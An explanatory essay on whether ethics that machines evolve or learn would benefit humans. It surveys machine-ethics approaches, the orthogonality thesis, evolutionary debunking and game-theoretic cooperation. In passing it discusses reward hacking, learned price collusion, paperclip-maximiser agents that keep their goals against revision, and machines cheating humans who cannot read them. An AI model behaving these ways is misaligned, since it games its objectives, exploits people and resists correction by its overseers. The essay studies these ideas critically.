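# Would Ethics That Machines Evolve or Learn for Themselves Benefit Humankind?

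## What it means for a machine to evolve or learn its ethics

Researchers in machine ethics, a field shared between computer science and philosophy, try to make computers and robots behave in morally acceptable ways. Their oldest method is to write down rules for the machine to follow. In much of current AI, engineers instead set up a process of training or competition, through which the machine develops a way of treating others that nobody has spelled out. Would norms acquired this way benefit humankind, and does anything guarantee that they would?

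Pricing software offers a small, concrete example of machines learning a norm. In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues had learning algorithms repeatedly set prices against one another in a simulated market. Without being instructed to collude, the algorithms learned to hold prices above the competitive level and to answer any undercutting with a temporary price war. This is a norm in the behavioural sense, a pattern of behaviour that members of a group keep up by how they react to conformity and deviation. Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, use the experiment to illustrate how arbitrary norms can be, since the prices the algorithms settled on varied across 1,000 runs with identical settings, depending on how their interactions unfolded. The norm benefits the sellers, while buyers pay higher prices. The buyers are outsiders, people who are affected by a group's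 norms but cannot reward or punish its members.

Calling a price cartel "ethics" deliberately stretches the word. Cave, Nyrup and colleagues (2018), in *Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics*, distinguish a machine that behaves acceptably from one that can reason about ethical problems. A cash machine that doesn't defraud its users behaves acceptably without any reasoning. Whether people benefit from a machine's norms depends first on how it behaves, so the question of whether it understands anything can wait for now. Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006), in *Why Machine Ethics?*, likewise put aside whether a machine can be genuinely ethical and ask how to get it to act as if it were.

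### Top-down, bottom-up and hybrid approaches

The field usually follows Allen, Smit and Wallach (2005), who in *Artificial Morality* divided the strategies for building moral machines into top-down, bottom-up and hybrid. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, credit them with the first high-level classification. Wallach, Allen and Franklin (2011), in *Consciousness and Ethics*, trace the top-down and bottom-up categories to earlier papers, from 1991 and 2000. They say the later work identified the limits of each approach and proposed that sophisticated moral machines may need both.

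A top-down approach gives the machine explicit moral rules or principles to apply. Wallach (2007), in *Implementing moral decision making faculties in computers and robots*, lists the golden rule, utilitarianism and Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics as candidates. People can read the rules and check the machine against them, but the rules can conflict. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment in AI Agents*, recall an Asimov story in which a robot stands still while its human colleagues are in danger, because every available movement brings it closer to breaking one law or another. They add that nobody has yet defined "harm" for a robot that could face any situation.

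In a bottom-up approach, the machine acquires moral behaviour through evolution, reward, examples or interaction, without stated principles. The designer builds an environment, and any goal is what Wallach calls "an ideal to be discovered". Tennant and colleagues credit this approach with adaptability and with picking up preferences that people hold but cannot put into words, but they list "No guarantees" among its disadvantages.

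Hybrid approaches combine stated principles with learning. In Constitutional AI, a method for training language models, developers write principles in plain English and prompt other models to judge outputs by them. They use those judgements to train a further model that scores answers, and use the scores to train the language model itself. People choose the principles, but the link between principles and behaviour is learned and hard to inspect. This is one reason Tennant and colleagues prefer to describe a continuum between top-down rules and learning. Wallach doubts that top-down rules based on any single ethical theory could guarantee behaviour acceptable to everyone.

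### The hope of evolving morality again

Part of the appeal of bottom-up methods came from biology. In 1975 the biologist E. O. Wilson proposed that ethics be "removed temporarily from the hands of the philosophers and biologicized". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology* places this proposal at the emergence of sociobiology. If natural selection had given animals some disposition to cooperate and be fair, selection inside a computer might produce a similar disposition in programs. The philosopher Peter Danielson and others tested the idea on artificial life, meaning populations of programs that multiply, vary and compete. J. Storrs Hall later argued that machines could evolve a conscience.

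Wallach reported this hope with both interest and doubts. In a shorter article, Wallach (2007) asked how anyone would specify the survival of the "most moral", because evolutionary methods need a criterion of success. He also observed that greed may be essential to evolution, so evolving an agent could reintroduce a motive that computers otherwise have the advantage of lacking. Allen and colleagues thought that raising a machine as people raise children seemed more practical, but they pointed out that the process is unreliable even with children.

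Later surveys suggest that evolved morality was far from the engineering mainstream. Tolmeijer and colleagues collected 49 papers describing 48 ethical machines, but excluded simulations in which ethics simply emerges, for instance from an evolutionary algorithm, without any validation. That rule is fair for a survey of working designs. It also points to a gap in such simulations, since showing that a population ends up cooperating does not show that its cooperation is good for anybody else.

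### Four sources of norms

Selection, reward, human data and interaction can each put a norm into a machine, and they do so by different routes.

In selection, a program runs a population of agents, each with its own way of behaving, scores them over their "lifetimes", copies the high scorers with small random changes, and discards the rest. Evolved ethics are norms that spread because the agents that follow them are copied more. Any behaviour that raises the score spreads, whether or not the experimenter intended it.

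Reinforcement learning uses reward to train a single agent. The agent observes its situation, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. Over many trials it adjusts its policy, the mapping from situations to actions, to collect more total reward, usually counting distant rewards for less than near ones. It also tries some actions at random to discover options it would otherwise ignore. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, describes a well-known failure in which an agent trained to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners went in circles collecting points and never finished the race.

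Training on human data exposes a machine to people's conduct and judgements. Language models begin with pre-training, in which they learn to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text and so absorb a great deal about how people praise, blame and excuse one another. Fine-tuning then trains the model further towards wanted behaviour. In one common form, people rank the model's answers, and reinforcement learning makes highly ranked kinds of answer more likely. Tennant and colleagues relay a worry that fine-tuning may only put a "safety wrapper" around an unchanged core, which would make the good behaviour easy to remove. Another method, inverse reinforcement learning, infers what an agent wants from what it does, although the same action can fit many different wants.

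Interaction produces norms that no member of a group had beforehand. For this to happen, according to Anagnou and Salge, the agents must be able to affect one another. Each must have a stake, meaning something it acts as if it cares about, and the others must be able to reward or punish it through that stake. Similar groups must also be able to settle on different patterns of behaviour. Animals that all drink at the only waterhole in a dry landscape therefore don't have a norm of drinking there, because the landscape explains the behaviour. One proposed test is to remove the agents' power over each other's stakes and see whether the pattern collapses. These conditions don't restrict what the norm can be, and Anagnou and Salge cite a 1992 result by Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson that punishment can stabilise almost any behaviour in a group, whatever its other consequences.

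Real systems combine these sources. The pricing algorithms learned from both reward and interaction. A chatbot learns from human data and then from reward, and it also learns from interaction once it acts over many steps alongside other agents. Norms that an agent picks up from any of these sources, in training or in use, are learned ethics.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Researchers who study how cooperation arises often use a game in which two players choose simultaneously, without talking, whether to cooperate or defect. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) uses what it calls the canonical payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. In each cell below, your points come before the other player's.

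| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| You defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, defecting gets you 5 instead of 3. If the other player defects, defecting gets you 1 instead of 0. So defecting gets you more whatever the other player does, and two players who both see this get 1 each when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

Cooperation can score higher than defection when the game is repeated. Suppose you play ten rounds against someone who cooperates at first and then copies your previous move. Cooperating throughout scores 30 points, while defecting throughout scores 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, or 14. Cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the tenth scores 32, so players who know which round is last still have a reason to defect in it. People often come to cooperate in such games, but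 according to Tennant and colleagues, agents trained only to maximise their own payoff often learn to defect.

"Cooperate" is a technical term here for what the players do for each other, and the table doesn't include anyone else. Two sellers who both keep their prices up are cooperating in this sense.

### Three meanings of "benefit humankind"

A machine might benefit humankind by serving human interests, leaving people healthier, safer, freer or otherwise better off. It might match human values, acting as people think it should. Or it might do what is morally right, regardless of who gains. Gabriel makes finer distinctions, separating instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences, interests and values, and asks whether an agent should do what a person intends or what is good for that person.

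A person's interests and values can conflict. For example, a care robot's patient might refuse a drug that would add years to his life, because it dulls his mind and he cares more about thinking clearly. If the robot slips the drug into his tea, it serves his interest in living longer but violates his values. If it respects his refusal, it does the reverse. A full record of the man's health and opinions would not settle which action is right.

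*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) observes that a person may click on a link without benefiting from it or valuing it, and that systems built to satisfy users' preferences can harm society, for example by spreading misinformation to increase engagement. *Position: Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2024) lists objections to relying on preferences, including that people want things that harm them and that they adapt their wants to their circumstances, which makes those wants a poor guide to what they deserve.

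A machine's ethics can match people's values and still be wrong. A machine that faithfully learned the values of a slaveholding society would have learned to defend slavery. Gabriel uses the distinction between facts and values to argue that what people do and believe cannot by itself settle what anyone ought to do, because people can be mistaken. In *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021) likewise warn that instructions, intentions and preferences can all be misinformed, irrational or unethical.

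Doing right may require humans to give something up. Cave and colleagues define an ethically aligned machine as one that adequately preserves the interests and values of the relevant stakeholders, and ask whether the stakeholders include only humans. If farm animals' suffering matters as much as some philosophers think, a machine that acted rightly might close farms that many people depend on. That machine could be morally admirable and still fail to benefit humankind in either of the other senses.

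### What a guarantee would require

A guarantee is a reason why every agent that a given process produces would benefit humans, where the process and the meaning of "benefit" are fixed in advance. If the process produces even one agent that doesn't benefit humans, the guarantee fails.

This is a demanding standard, and it is easy to read too much into a failure to meet it. If a process yields 1,000 agents and one is harmful, the process cannot guarantee harmless agents, but the other 999 are fine, and someone deciding whether to use the process would want to know that. A counterexample does not show how often harm occurs or how bad it usually is. The pricing experiment disproves the claim that any norm learning agents settle on will serve everyone it affects, but it does not show that most such norms resemble cartels.

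A run of good results cannot guarantee that a process will always produce harmless agents. If 1,000 agents in a row turn out harmless, the usual statistical bound (at 95% confidence) still allows a failure rate of about 3 in 1,000, and even that holds only for new agents made and tested under the same conditions. A guarantee has to come from an argument about the process, although a run of successes can make one unnecessary for practical purposes.

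Defenders can also respond to a counterexample by narrowing the process, for instance by adding a regulator that fines colluding sellers. This is often sensible engineering, but any guarantee then depends partly on the regulator rather than on evolution or learning alone.

### Three arguments for a guarantee

One argument is that there are moral truths, and that a sufficiently intelligent machine would discover them by reasoning, as it would discover mathematical truths, and act on them. On this view, the machine would do what is right, which would benefit humans if morality requires treating them well.

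A second argument is that selection and reward will both favour cooperative norms, because agents that deal with one another repeatedly do better by cooperating than by cheating, and that humans will share in the gains.

The remaining argument is that machines pick up human values by imitation when they learn from human language, choices and feedback, much as a child absorbs the morals of the people around it. Their goals for humankind would therefore roughly match what humankind wants for itself.

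## Does intelligence lead to a morality that protects humans?

The hope that intelligent machines will discover morality for themselves rests on four claims: that some moral truths hold regardless of what anyone thinks, that intelligent machines would discover them, that discovering them would motivate the machines to follow them, and that following them means treating humans well. Intelligence alone guarantees that machines will treat humans well only if all four claims are true. In that case, it would hardly matter whether a machine's norms came from evolution, reward or human text, because an intelligent enough machine would correct its own mistakes.

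The hope that intelligence leads to morality has a precedent in Immanuel Kant's ethics. Rini explains in *Raising good robots* that, for Kant, morality is whatever any fully rational agent would choose to do, so the rule against lying binds every being that can think for itself and act on reasons. The rule doesn't bind animals, because they act from instinct, but it would bind a robot that could reason and choose. Rini calls views of this kind "Celestial" because they place morality beyond human nature, and counts Plato and the utilitarian Henry Sidgwick among their defenders.

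On the rival "Organic" view, morality grows out of the nature of a particular kind of creature. Rini traces this view from Aristotle through David Hume and Charles Darwin to Bernard Williams. Organic philosophers still expect people to examine the values they inherit and correct mistakes, such as valuing men above women without any plausible justification. But a creature with a different nature could reflect just as carefully and reach a different morality. Rini imagines robots that show moral concern for humans, other robots, most animals and sofas, which they protect as carefully as we protect babies. If the Organic view is correct, these robots may be making no mistake for greater intelligence to correct.

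### Why a brilliant machine might not care

Myers and Everett observe in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* that people often tacitly assume a more capable machine will also be safer. A proposal by the philosopher Peter Railton, which Dung discusses in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, gives this assumption some support. Railton proposes that learning to respond to the moral features of a situation and learning to respond to its other features depend on each other. His evidence includes the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. If he is right, a system would normally acquire moral abilities as it became highly intelligent, and nobody could easily remove them without damaging its other abilities.

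In a summary for general readers, Dung adds an example from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who points out that very few great scientists and intellectuals of the twentieth century supported Nazi Germany. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the regime began dismissing Jewish scientists in 1933, so many of those who left had little choice. Two Nobel laureates in physics, Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, did back Hitler.

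The orthogonality thesis is the standard statement of the opposing view. It holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. Such skill can serve any end, including counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay or making as many paperclips as possible. Bostrom allows some exceptions, since a very simple mind may be unable to hold complicated goals, and a mind that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is about what is possible, not how often machines would have a given goal.

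Hume thought that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. If so, learning what is right or wrong could not by itself motivate an agent, which would directly support Bostrom's thesis. But the thesis could hold even if Hume was wrong. Perhaps some beliefs do motivate an agent, but its other desires are strong enough to override them. Or perhaps an agent can become extremely intelligent without ever acquiring such beliefs.

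Bostrom borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to any that will fall on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thinks this preference is irrational. Bostrom answers that the man could still be a superb planner. A fully rational agent might be moral, as Kant believed, but a machine might be powerful enough to do enormous harm without being fully rational.

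Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, think that this answer shifts between two kinds of intelligence. People who worry that a machine will escape human control picture general intelligence, like ours but greater, but to defend the orthogonality thesis they picture an optimiser that takes its goal as given. People can examine their goals and abandon them. Someone raised to count sand, for example, could come to see that it was pointless. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that surpassed people in nearly every kind of thinking could not do the same.

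Dung argues that an intelligent machine could probably change its goals but might have no motive to do so. A machine whose only final goal was making paperclips might write the world's best ethics papers, but changing that goal would lead to fewer paperclips, so the machine would judge the change to be a mistake. Dung compares it to a footballer who wants his team to win. If he stopped wanting that, he might join the other side, so his present goal gives him a reason to keep it. Bostrom describes the same incentive and lists exceptions, such as an agent that already has the final goal of becoming more compassionate.

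Humans do revise what they want most, though, and Dung offers two explanations. One is that our real final goals are basic drives, for food and oxygen, which we never revise. This is not very convincing, because hunger strikers still have the drive for food but act against it on principle. The other is that today's machines get their goals differently from us. In reinforcement learning the designer sets the reward, and the system can become excellent at collecting almost any reward, however pointless, like the boat in the game CoastRunners that circled for points. Dung leaves open whether just any reward could be used to train a very broad range of abilities, and whether the reasoning extends to systems trained in other ways.

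So the thesis holds as a claim about what is possible, which is enough to show that intelligence does not guarantee a morality that protects humans. It does not establish that goals and intelligence are unrelated in the machines people will build. Dung acknowledges that Railton's proposal is strictly compatible with the thesis.

### Three routes to benevolence

Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, examine three routes by which greater intelligence might make an agent kinder. The agent might help humans because doing so benefits it, acquire a lasting benevolent disposition, or come to value human welfare for its own sake. They conclude that each route is either insufficient or unlikely to work without deliberate design.

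Helping humans benefits an agent only while they can reward or punish it. This is a matter of strategy, which belongs with the evolution of cooperation. Strategy could also lead to a lasting disposition. Bostrom notes that an agent might adopt promise-keeping as a final goal, and let others verify that it had, to win their trust. But it would first need to want something from them. According to a page on the forum LessWrong, Fox and Shulman think a sufficiently powerful agent is unlikely to come to value people for their own sake, because replacing its current goals would usually make it worse at achieving them.

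In *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?*, Lincoln Cannon (2010) responded to a talk in which Fox pointed out that only a narrow set of the possible arrangements of atoms leaves humanity alive, so most complex goals would be bad for us. Cannon agreed that engineers should design benevolence in rather than wait for it to emerge. But he objected that people and even existing programs hold competing goals and shift between them according to context, so a perfectly fixed goal may be a poor model of a very intelligent mind. This criticism is fair, but a mind with shifting goals could also shift away from benevolence, so its flexibility would not guarantee human safety.

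### Can a moral belief motivate by itself?

Olle Häggström raised a more technical objection to the orthogonality thesis in 2018, which Dung considers carefully. Suppose that there are objective moral truths, as moral realism holds, and that we can know them. Suppose also that a strong form of moral internalism is true, so anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is necessarily motivated to do it. A superintelligence would then know the moral truths, judge that it ought to follow them, and therefore want to follow them.

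These are respectable assumptions. Dung cites the 2020 PhilPapers survey, in which about 65% of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards realism and about 41% towards internalism. So at most 41% could hold both views, and Dung expects realists to be more inclined than others to reject internalism. Many internalists also defend a weaker version, on which moral judgements motivate only people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a machine might be neither.

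Dung's main reply is to grant strong internalism and examine what it means. An amoralist might be a professor who writes excellent ethics papers and gives sound moral advice but feels no pull to follow it. Strong internalists accept that such people can exist but deny that the professor is making genuine moral judgements, perhaps because he uses "ought" only to report what other people call obligatory. A superintelligence could likewise say that killing is wrong and then turn everyone into paperclips. The internalist can say that it never sincerely judged killing to be wrong, but this would not have prevented the deaths.

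A defender of convergence would have to show that a machine cannot become highly intelligent without making genuine moral judgements, the kind that come with a motive. Internalism doesn't show this, because it is a view about what counts as a moral judgement.

### Two attempts to connect understanding with care

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, tries to supply the missing connection from premises that Bostrom accepts. The programmers of the paperclip machine can't fully specify its goal, including whether staples count, or clips too flimsy to hold paper, or clips in a world where nobody is left to use them. The machine will therefore have to learn what its final goal is. To learn this, it needs a standard of success, but any goal that served as the standard would seem to be the real final goal. Petersen's solution is for the machine to seek coherence among possible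 versions of its goal, its plans and its beliefs about the world, with all of them open to revision.

Coherence also has to hold over time. Parfit described a person who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. If a woman like this books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save money on the anaesthetic, she knows she will want to cancel when the day comes, so she must find a way to stop her later self from doing so. Petersen concludes that a coherent agent treats its future selves as partners in one project. For software that can split and copy itself, there is no sharp line between a future self and a descendant. Petersen sees no sharp line between the machine and its designers either, so learning its own goal would mean learning what they wanted. From there the machine would go on to reconcile the goals of everyone else. He suggests that this kind of reasoning plausibly just is ethical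 reasoning.

Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%. He recognises that a simple goal, such as making clips of one exact alloy, shape and size, might need no learning. He also cites Allan Gibbard's objection to Kantian arguments from consistency, that a thoroughly coherent Caligula could aim to maximise suffering. The backward step seems weakest to me, because a machine could work out what its makers wanted without adopting it, much as grown children often know what their parents hoped for and do something else.

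In *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?*, Pearce defines intelligence broadly enough to include feeling what others feel. A sociopath knows that his victims suffer but doesn't care, which Pearce regards as a gap in the sociopath's knowledge. A "full-spectrum" superintelligence would experience other minds' feelings directly, much as people with mirror-touch synaesthesia feel a touch on their own skin when they see somebody touch another person. Pearce argues that an agent that felt your pain as its own could not wantonly hurt you. One reader, G Gordon Worley III, commented that this assumes a machine would model others with the same machinery it uses to model itself, as humans do. Pearce accepts that an unfeeling machine could convert the world's matter into something terrible without understanding what it was doing. His argument therefore applies only to machines that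 feel what others feel, and other machines could still be just as dangerous.

### Different evolution, different morality

An argument from biology challenges the claim that there are moral truths to find. In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Darwin argued that any animal with strong social instincts would acquire a conscience once its intellect had developed far enough, though he did not expect it to match ours. If people grew up under the same conditions as hive-bees, he wrote, unmarried females would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers, mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering.

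Michael Ruse and E. O. Wilson took the thought further in *Moral Philosophy as Applied Science* (1986). They imagined an intelligent alien species that considered it highly moral to follow rules humans would find repugnant, such as rules calling for cannibalism or the killing of parents. They held that no moral principles exist outside the nature of particular species. A Celestial can answer that the bees and the aliens would be wrong, since disagreement doesn't prove that there is no moral truth. But humans also evolved, so they need some reason to think that they are the ones who got it right.

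Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, turns this demand into an argument against realism. The argument starts from the premise that natural selection has greatly influenced what humans value. People in very different societies agree that they have reason to do what helps them survive, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should repay kindness. The opposite judgements are conceivable, but creatures that lived by them would have left few descendants. Street thinks that selection shaped simpler tendencies, such as a chimpanzee's apparent sense that it should groom another that has groomed it, and that our considered judgements developed from these tendencies rather than being inherited fully formed.

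A realist must then say how this influence relates to the moral truths. If there is no relation, selection has pushed our values in directions unrelated to the truth, and most of them are probably mistaken. Skarsaune, in *Darwin and Moral Realism*, quotes Street's comparison with someone who sets out for Bermuda and lets the wind and tides determine the course. The realist could instead say that ancestors who grasped moral truths left more offspring, but Street considers this bad science. Parents who feel bound to care for their children will have more surviving children whether or not any such duty exists, so the truth of the belief adds nothing to the explanation. Street concludes that moral truths depend on our attitudes.

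Realists have answered in several ways. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, defends the idea that our moral attitudes track moral facts and argues that the three main objections to it fail. *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011), a course handout, presents another common response, that if the argument works against objective reasons for action, it works equally well against objective reasons for belief, which hardly anyone wants to give up.

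Skarsaune's own reply assumes that pleasure is usually good, and pain usually bad, for whoever feels it. Selection made our ancestors enjoy food, company and their children's welfare, and they came to value what they enjoyed. If the assumption is true, those things were good for them because they were pleasant, so evolution produced both the value and the belief in it. The reply therefore doesn't need to claim that our ancestors detected moral truths. If the assumption is false, Skarsaune adds, many of our beliefs about value are wrong regardless of what Darwin showed. David Enoch gives a similar reply, but assumes that survival is good.

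These replies may show that humans can still have moral knowledge, but they offer humans little protection from other evolved minds. If a population of programs evolved to take pleasure in acquiring more computers, Skarsaune's reasoning would imply that acquiring computers was usually good for the programs, and would give them no reason to leave any for us. Street's alternative offers no more protection, because different moral truths could apply to creatures with different attitudes.

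### Human values as the target

An obvious response is to give machines our morality instead of hoping they will find morality themselves. Dale and Saad (2024) argue in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* that the evolutionary challenge applies to this approach too. If you believed that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then learned that somebody had slipped you a pill designed to produce that belief, you would lose your justification for it, though it could still be true by luck. According to evolutionary debunking arguments, natural selection shaped our moral beliefs in a way that undermines our justification for them too.

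Philosophers have used some of these arguments to try to debunk particular values, including our taste for retribution, our egoism and our preference for our own species. The most ambitious version would debunk human values as a whole, leaving engineers unable to make even a reasonable guess about what to aim for. Telling the machine to follow the true moral theory, whatever it is, would not solve this problem, because choosing that instruction would also depend on a value judgement. Dale and Saad consider such sweeping arguments the least plausible, and they stress that the whole subject is extremely controversial. Their own case requires only that debunking arguments can reasonably lower our confidence in some of the values we would pass on.

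Saying that moral truths depend on human attitudes doesn't help much either, because that theory is also held by evolved minds. And if the truth is whatever people would accept after fully informed reflection, they might learn where their values came from and give some of them up.

Dale and Saad also warn that a capable machine that had learned human values might come across debunking arguments while in use and change its values in response. Hiding the arguments probably wouldn't work for long, and training the machine to accept only the good ones could misfire. A machine that had learned to reject favouritism towards humans as a relic of tribal instincts might go on to reject the special importance of friends and family. They recommend that machines err towards changing their values too little, because a proper response to these arguments would not make a dangerous machine safe, while an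 improper one could make almost any powerful machine dangerous.

### When the right thing is not good for us

Even a machine that found the moral truth and acted on it might not protect humans. Rini describes a driverless car carrying your two children on a slippery road when three other children appear ahead. It can hit the three, or swerve into a flooded ditch where your two will almost certainly drown. On an impartial Celestial view, your attachment to your own children is an accident of evolution, and the car should swerve. Humans as a group benefit here only because everyone involved is human. Pearce's superintelligence would care about all sentient beings, and Pearce doubts that it would want "omnivorous killer apes" like us to go on existing in our present form. Petersen's superintelligence would weigh the goals of all creatures.

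People would also struggle to recognise such a success. In 2016 the program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that baffled expert commentators, but it went on to win the game, which showed that the move was sound. Morality has no agreed score that could confirm a machine's judgement in the same way. Rini expects that a machine far ahead of us morally would look much like one that had gone badly wrong, and that we would switch off either.

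In *Homo sapiens 2.0*, Dietrich argues that once machines morally better than us exist, we should bring about our own extinction, a conclusion most people would resist. He holds that moral growth consists in realising that other beings matter as oneself does, and that we have a duty to keep growing. But evolution left humans with strong preferences for kin, group and mating, which he blames for child abuse, racism and rape, and he thinks we can't improve much further. Machines without that history could be better than we are. Intelligence alone wouldn't make them better, as the number of intelligent evil people shows, so engineers would have to add sympathy. These machines could then carry on what is valuable in human life, such as science and art.

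Much of Dietrich's argument is open to dispute. He is quick to infer a fixed limit on moral progress from contested evolutionary explanations of terrible behaviour, even though his own examples include societies that turned against slavery. The existence of better beings also doesn't imply that worse ones should disappear. And he argues that machines would be superior because they have no evolutionary past, an advantage that programs bred through competition might lose.

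Dietrich reasons that the machines would not kill anyone, because they would be morally superior. They would be considerate and honest, and they would see at once that slavery is wrong. But if Dietrich is right about what morality requires, they would also have no moral reason to want humankind to continue.

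## When evolved cooperation extends to humans, and when it does not

A machine might treat people well without knowing any moral truths or caring about anyone, simply because honest dealing benefits it. Similarly, a shopkeeper might give customers the right change just to keep their business.

### Why a selfish agent might keep its word

The philosopher David Gauthier developed an influential version of this idea in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He was a contractarian. Contractarians, in a tradition going back to Thomas Hobbes, think moral rules get their authority from agreement between people who are mainly self-interested. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* gives two motives for accepting such rules: other people can prey on us, and we can all gain by cooperating with them.

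An agreement to cooperate also creates a chance to cheat. In the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators score 3 each, but an agent that defects against a cooperator scores 5. A straightforward maximiser, in Gauthier's terms, always goes for the higher score, so it will promise to cooperate and then defect, and anyone who recognises this will refuse to deal with it. A constrained maximiser cooperates with agents it expects to cooperate, even when it could profit by cheating them, and defects against the rest. MacIntosh, in *Two Gauthiers?*, summarises the argument that it is rational to acquire a disposition to behave morally towards "those similarly disposed", because dealings with them then yield the most one can practically get.

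Koons (1994) lists two conditions that Gauthier set. Everyone must be better off when all are just than when all are unjust, and agents must be at least "translucent", meaning each has a reasonably good chance of telling what kind of agent the other is.

A calculation shows how much depends on that chance. Suppose half the agents in a population are constrained maximisers and half are cheats, and that each agent scores 1 whenever both defect. When two constrained maximisers meet, they recognise each other 80% of the time and score 3 each; otherwise both defect. When a constrained maximiser meets a cheat, it detects the cheat 80% of the time and both defect. The other 20% of the time, it scores 0 and the cheat scores 5. On average, constrained maximisers score 1.7 per meeting and cheats score 1.4, so honesty is the better strategy. If cheats go undetected 40% of the time, they average 1.8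 and constrained maximisers only 1.6.

People are hard to fool partly because they have practised reading one another all their lives. If a machine could read us but we could not read it, it could cheat us without being caught. Other machines might be able to inspect its code, and then it would have to be honest with them. If Gauthier's reasoning holds, machines could therefore become trustworthy to each other well before they became trustworthy to us.

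Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, finds that the argument works for a single rational agent joining a population of simple rule-followers, but that two rational agents facing each other will both choose constraint only under very demanding assumptions. This weakens the argument less for evolved programs, because many of them are simple rule-followers. Gauthier himself changed position in 2013 and redefined rational agents as ones that leave no joint gains unclaimed. That makes cooperation part of the definition of "rational", so it offers little reassurance about a machine that is merely very good at achieving its goals.

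Peter Danielson put Gauthier's idea into software. In *Artificial Morality* (1992), he built "moral robots", programs that played the prisoner's dilemma and similar games in a tournament and did better than their amoral competitors. He also stressed communication between players, who could test and copy one another's principles. According to Encyclopedia.com's entry *Artificial Morality*, researchers in this early work expected ethics to achieve cooperation even in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, which game theorists consider impossible. Later researchers expected less of ethics.

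Danielson's most successful kind of player, the reciprocal cooperator, is less friendly than the phrase "moral robot" suggests. A conditional cooperator cooperates with anyone who will cooperate in return, but a reciprocal cooperator does so only when the other player would otherwise defect. It defects against a player that cooperates no matter what, and scores 5 instead of 3. Danielson follows the chapter on reciprocal cooperation with one called "A moral monster?" Programs like this could be fair to one another and still exploit people who were unconditionally kind, or who depended on the machines too much to withdraw their cooperation.

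### Consciences that evolve

Unlike Gauthier's agents, most people follow moral rules without calculating what the rules do for them. *Ethics for Machines* (Hall, 2000) compares moral codes to the grammars of languages. Children absorb the grammar of their native language without studying it, and the structure of the brain limits which grammars they can learn. Hall thinks we have a similar instinct for learning moral codes, which vary between cultures but only within limits.

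In Hall's account, the rules can start out at random. They spread if obeying them, even against self-interest and common sense, helps a society to prosper, because successful societies grow, conquer others and attract imitators. Hall argues that before modern science a code could be "smarter" than the people who obeyed it, because it had evolved to cope with long-term effects that none of them understood. Some useless rules would also survive, as some useless genes do.

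Hall expects the same process to give robots consciences eventually. He also sees a pressure to include more people and groups, since groups that merge their moral codes gain in trade and security. But he thinks that if machines were left to evolve ethics themselves, there would be many societies of AIs, and most would die off because their poor early ethics made them waste too much time fighting each other. "Personally I don't want to wait," he writes. He wants people to build consciences into machines from the start, and he trusts that a machine as intelligent as we are would see the point of having one. He warns against rules that merely single humans out for special treatment, because smarter machines would find the loopholes or reprogram themselves.

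Hall's reservation is serious because humans would have to live alongside all those failed societies during the wait, and a war between them could kill us whether or not a better one came later.

Peter Voss objected in *Critique of Josh Hall's 'Ethics for Machines'* that Hall neither clearly defines nor justifies the goal of "group dynamism". Even a successful society can be dynamic at somebody else's expense, and Hall himself cites the historically common practice of slavery as evidence that a viable code can give different people very different standing. Hall also says that the pressure to include others operates only where competition for resources is not too great. Machines and humans might compete for electricity and land, which would weaken that pressure.

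### How much the future has to matter

In a single-round game, cooperation depends on recognising the other player's character. In a repeated game, players can also use each move to reward or punish earlier ones, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* explains. Whether a selfish agent then keeps cooperating depends on how much it cares about the next round.

Call the payoff for cheating a cooperator T (5 in the usual table), the payoff for mutual cooperation R (3), and the payoff when both defect P (1). Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight an agent gives to the next round compared with the present one. It falls if the agent is impatient or if there may not be a next round. Now suppose the agent's partner cooperates until the first defection and never again afterwards. An agent that always cooperates gets

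R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ).

An agent that cheats gets T once and P in every later round:

T + δP / (1 − δ).

Cooperating is at least as good when the first amount is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

With the usual payoffs this is 2/4, or 0.5. If δ is just the chance of another round, the partnership has to last two rounds on average, which most working relationships easily do.

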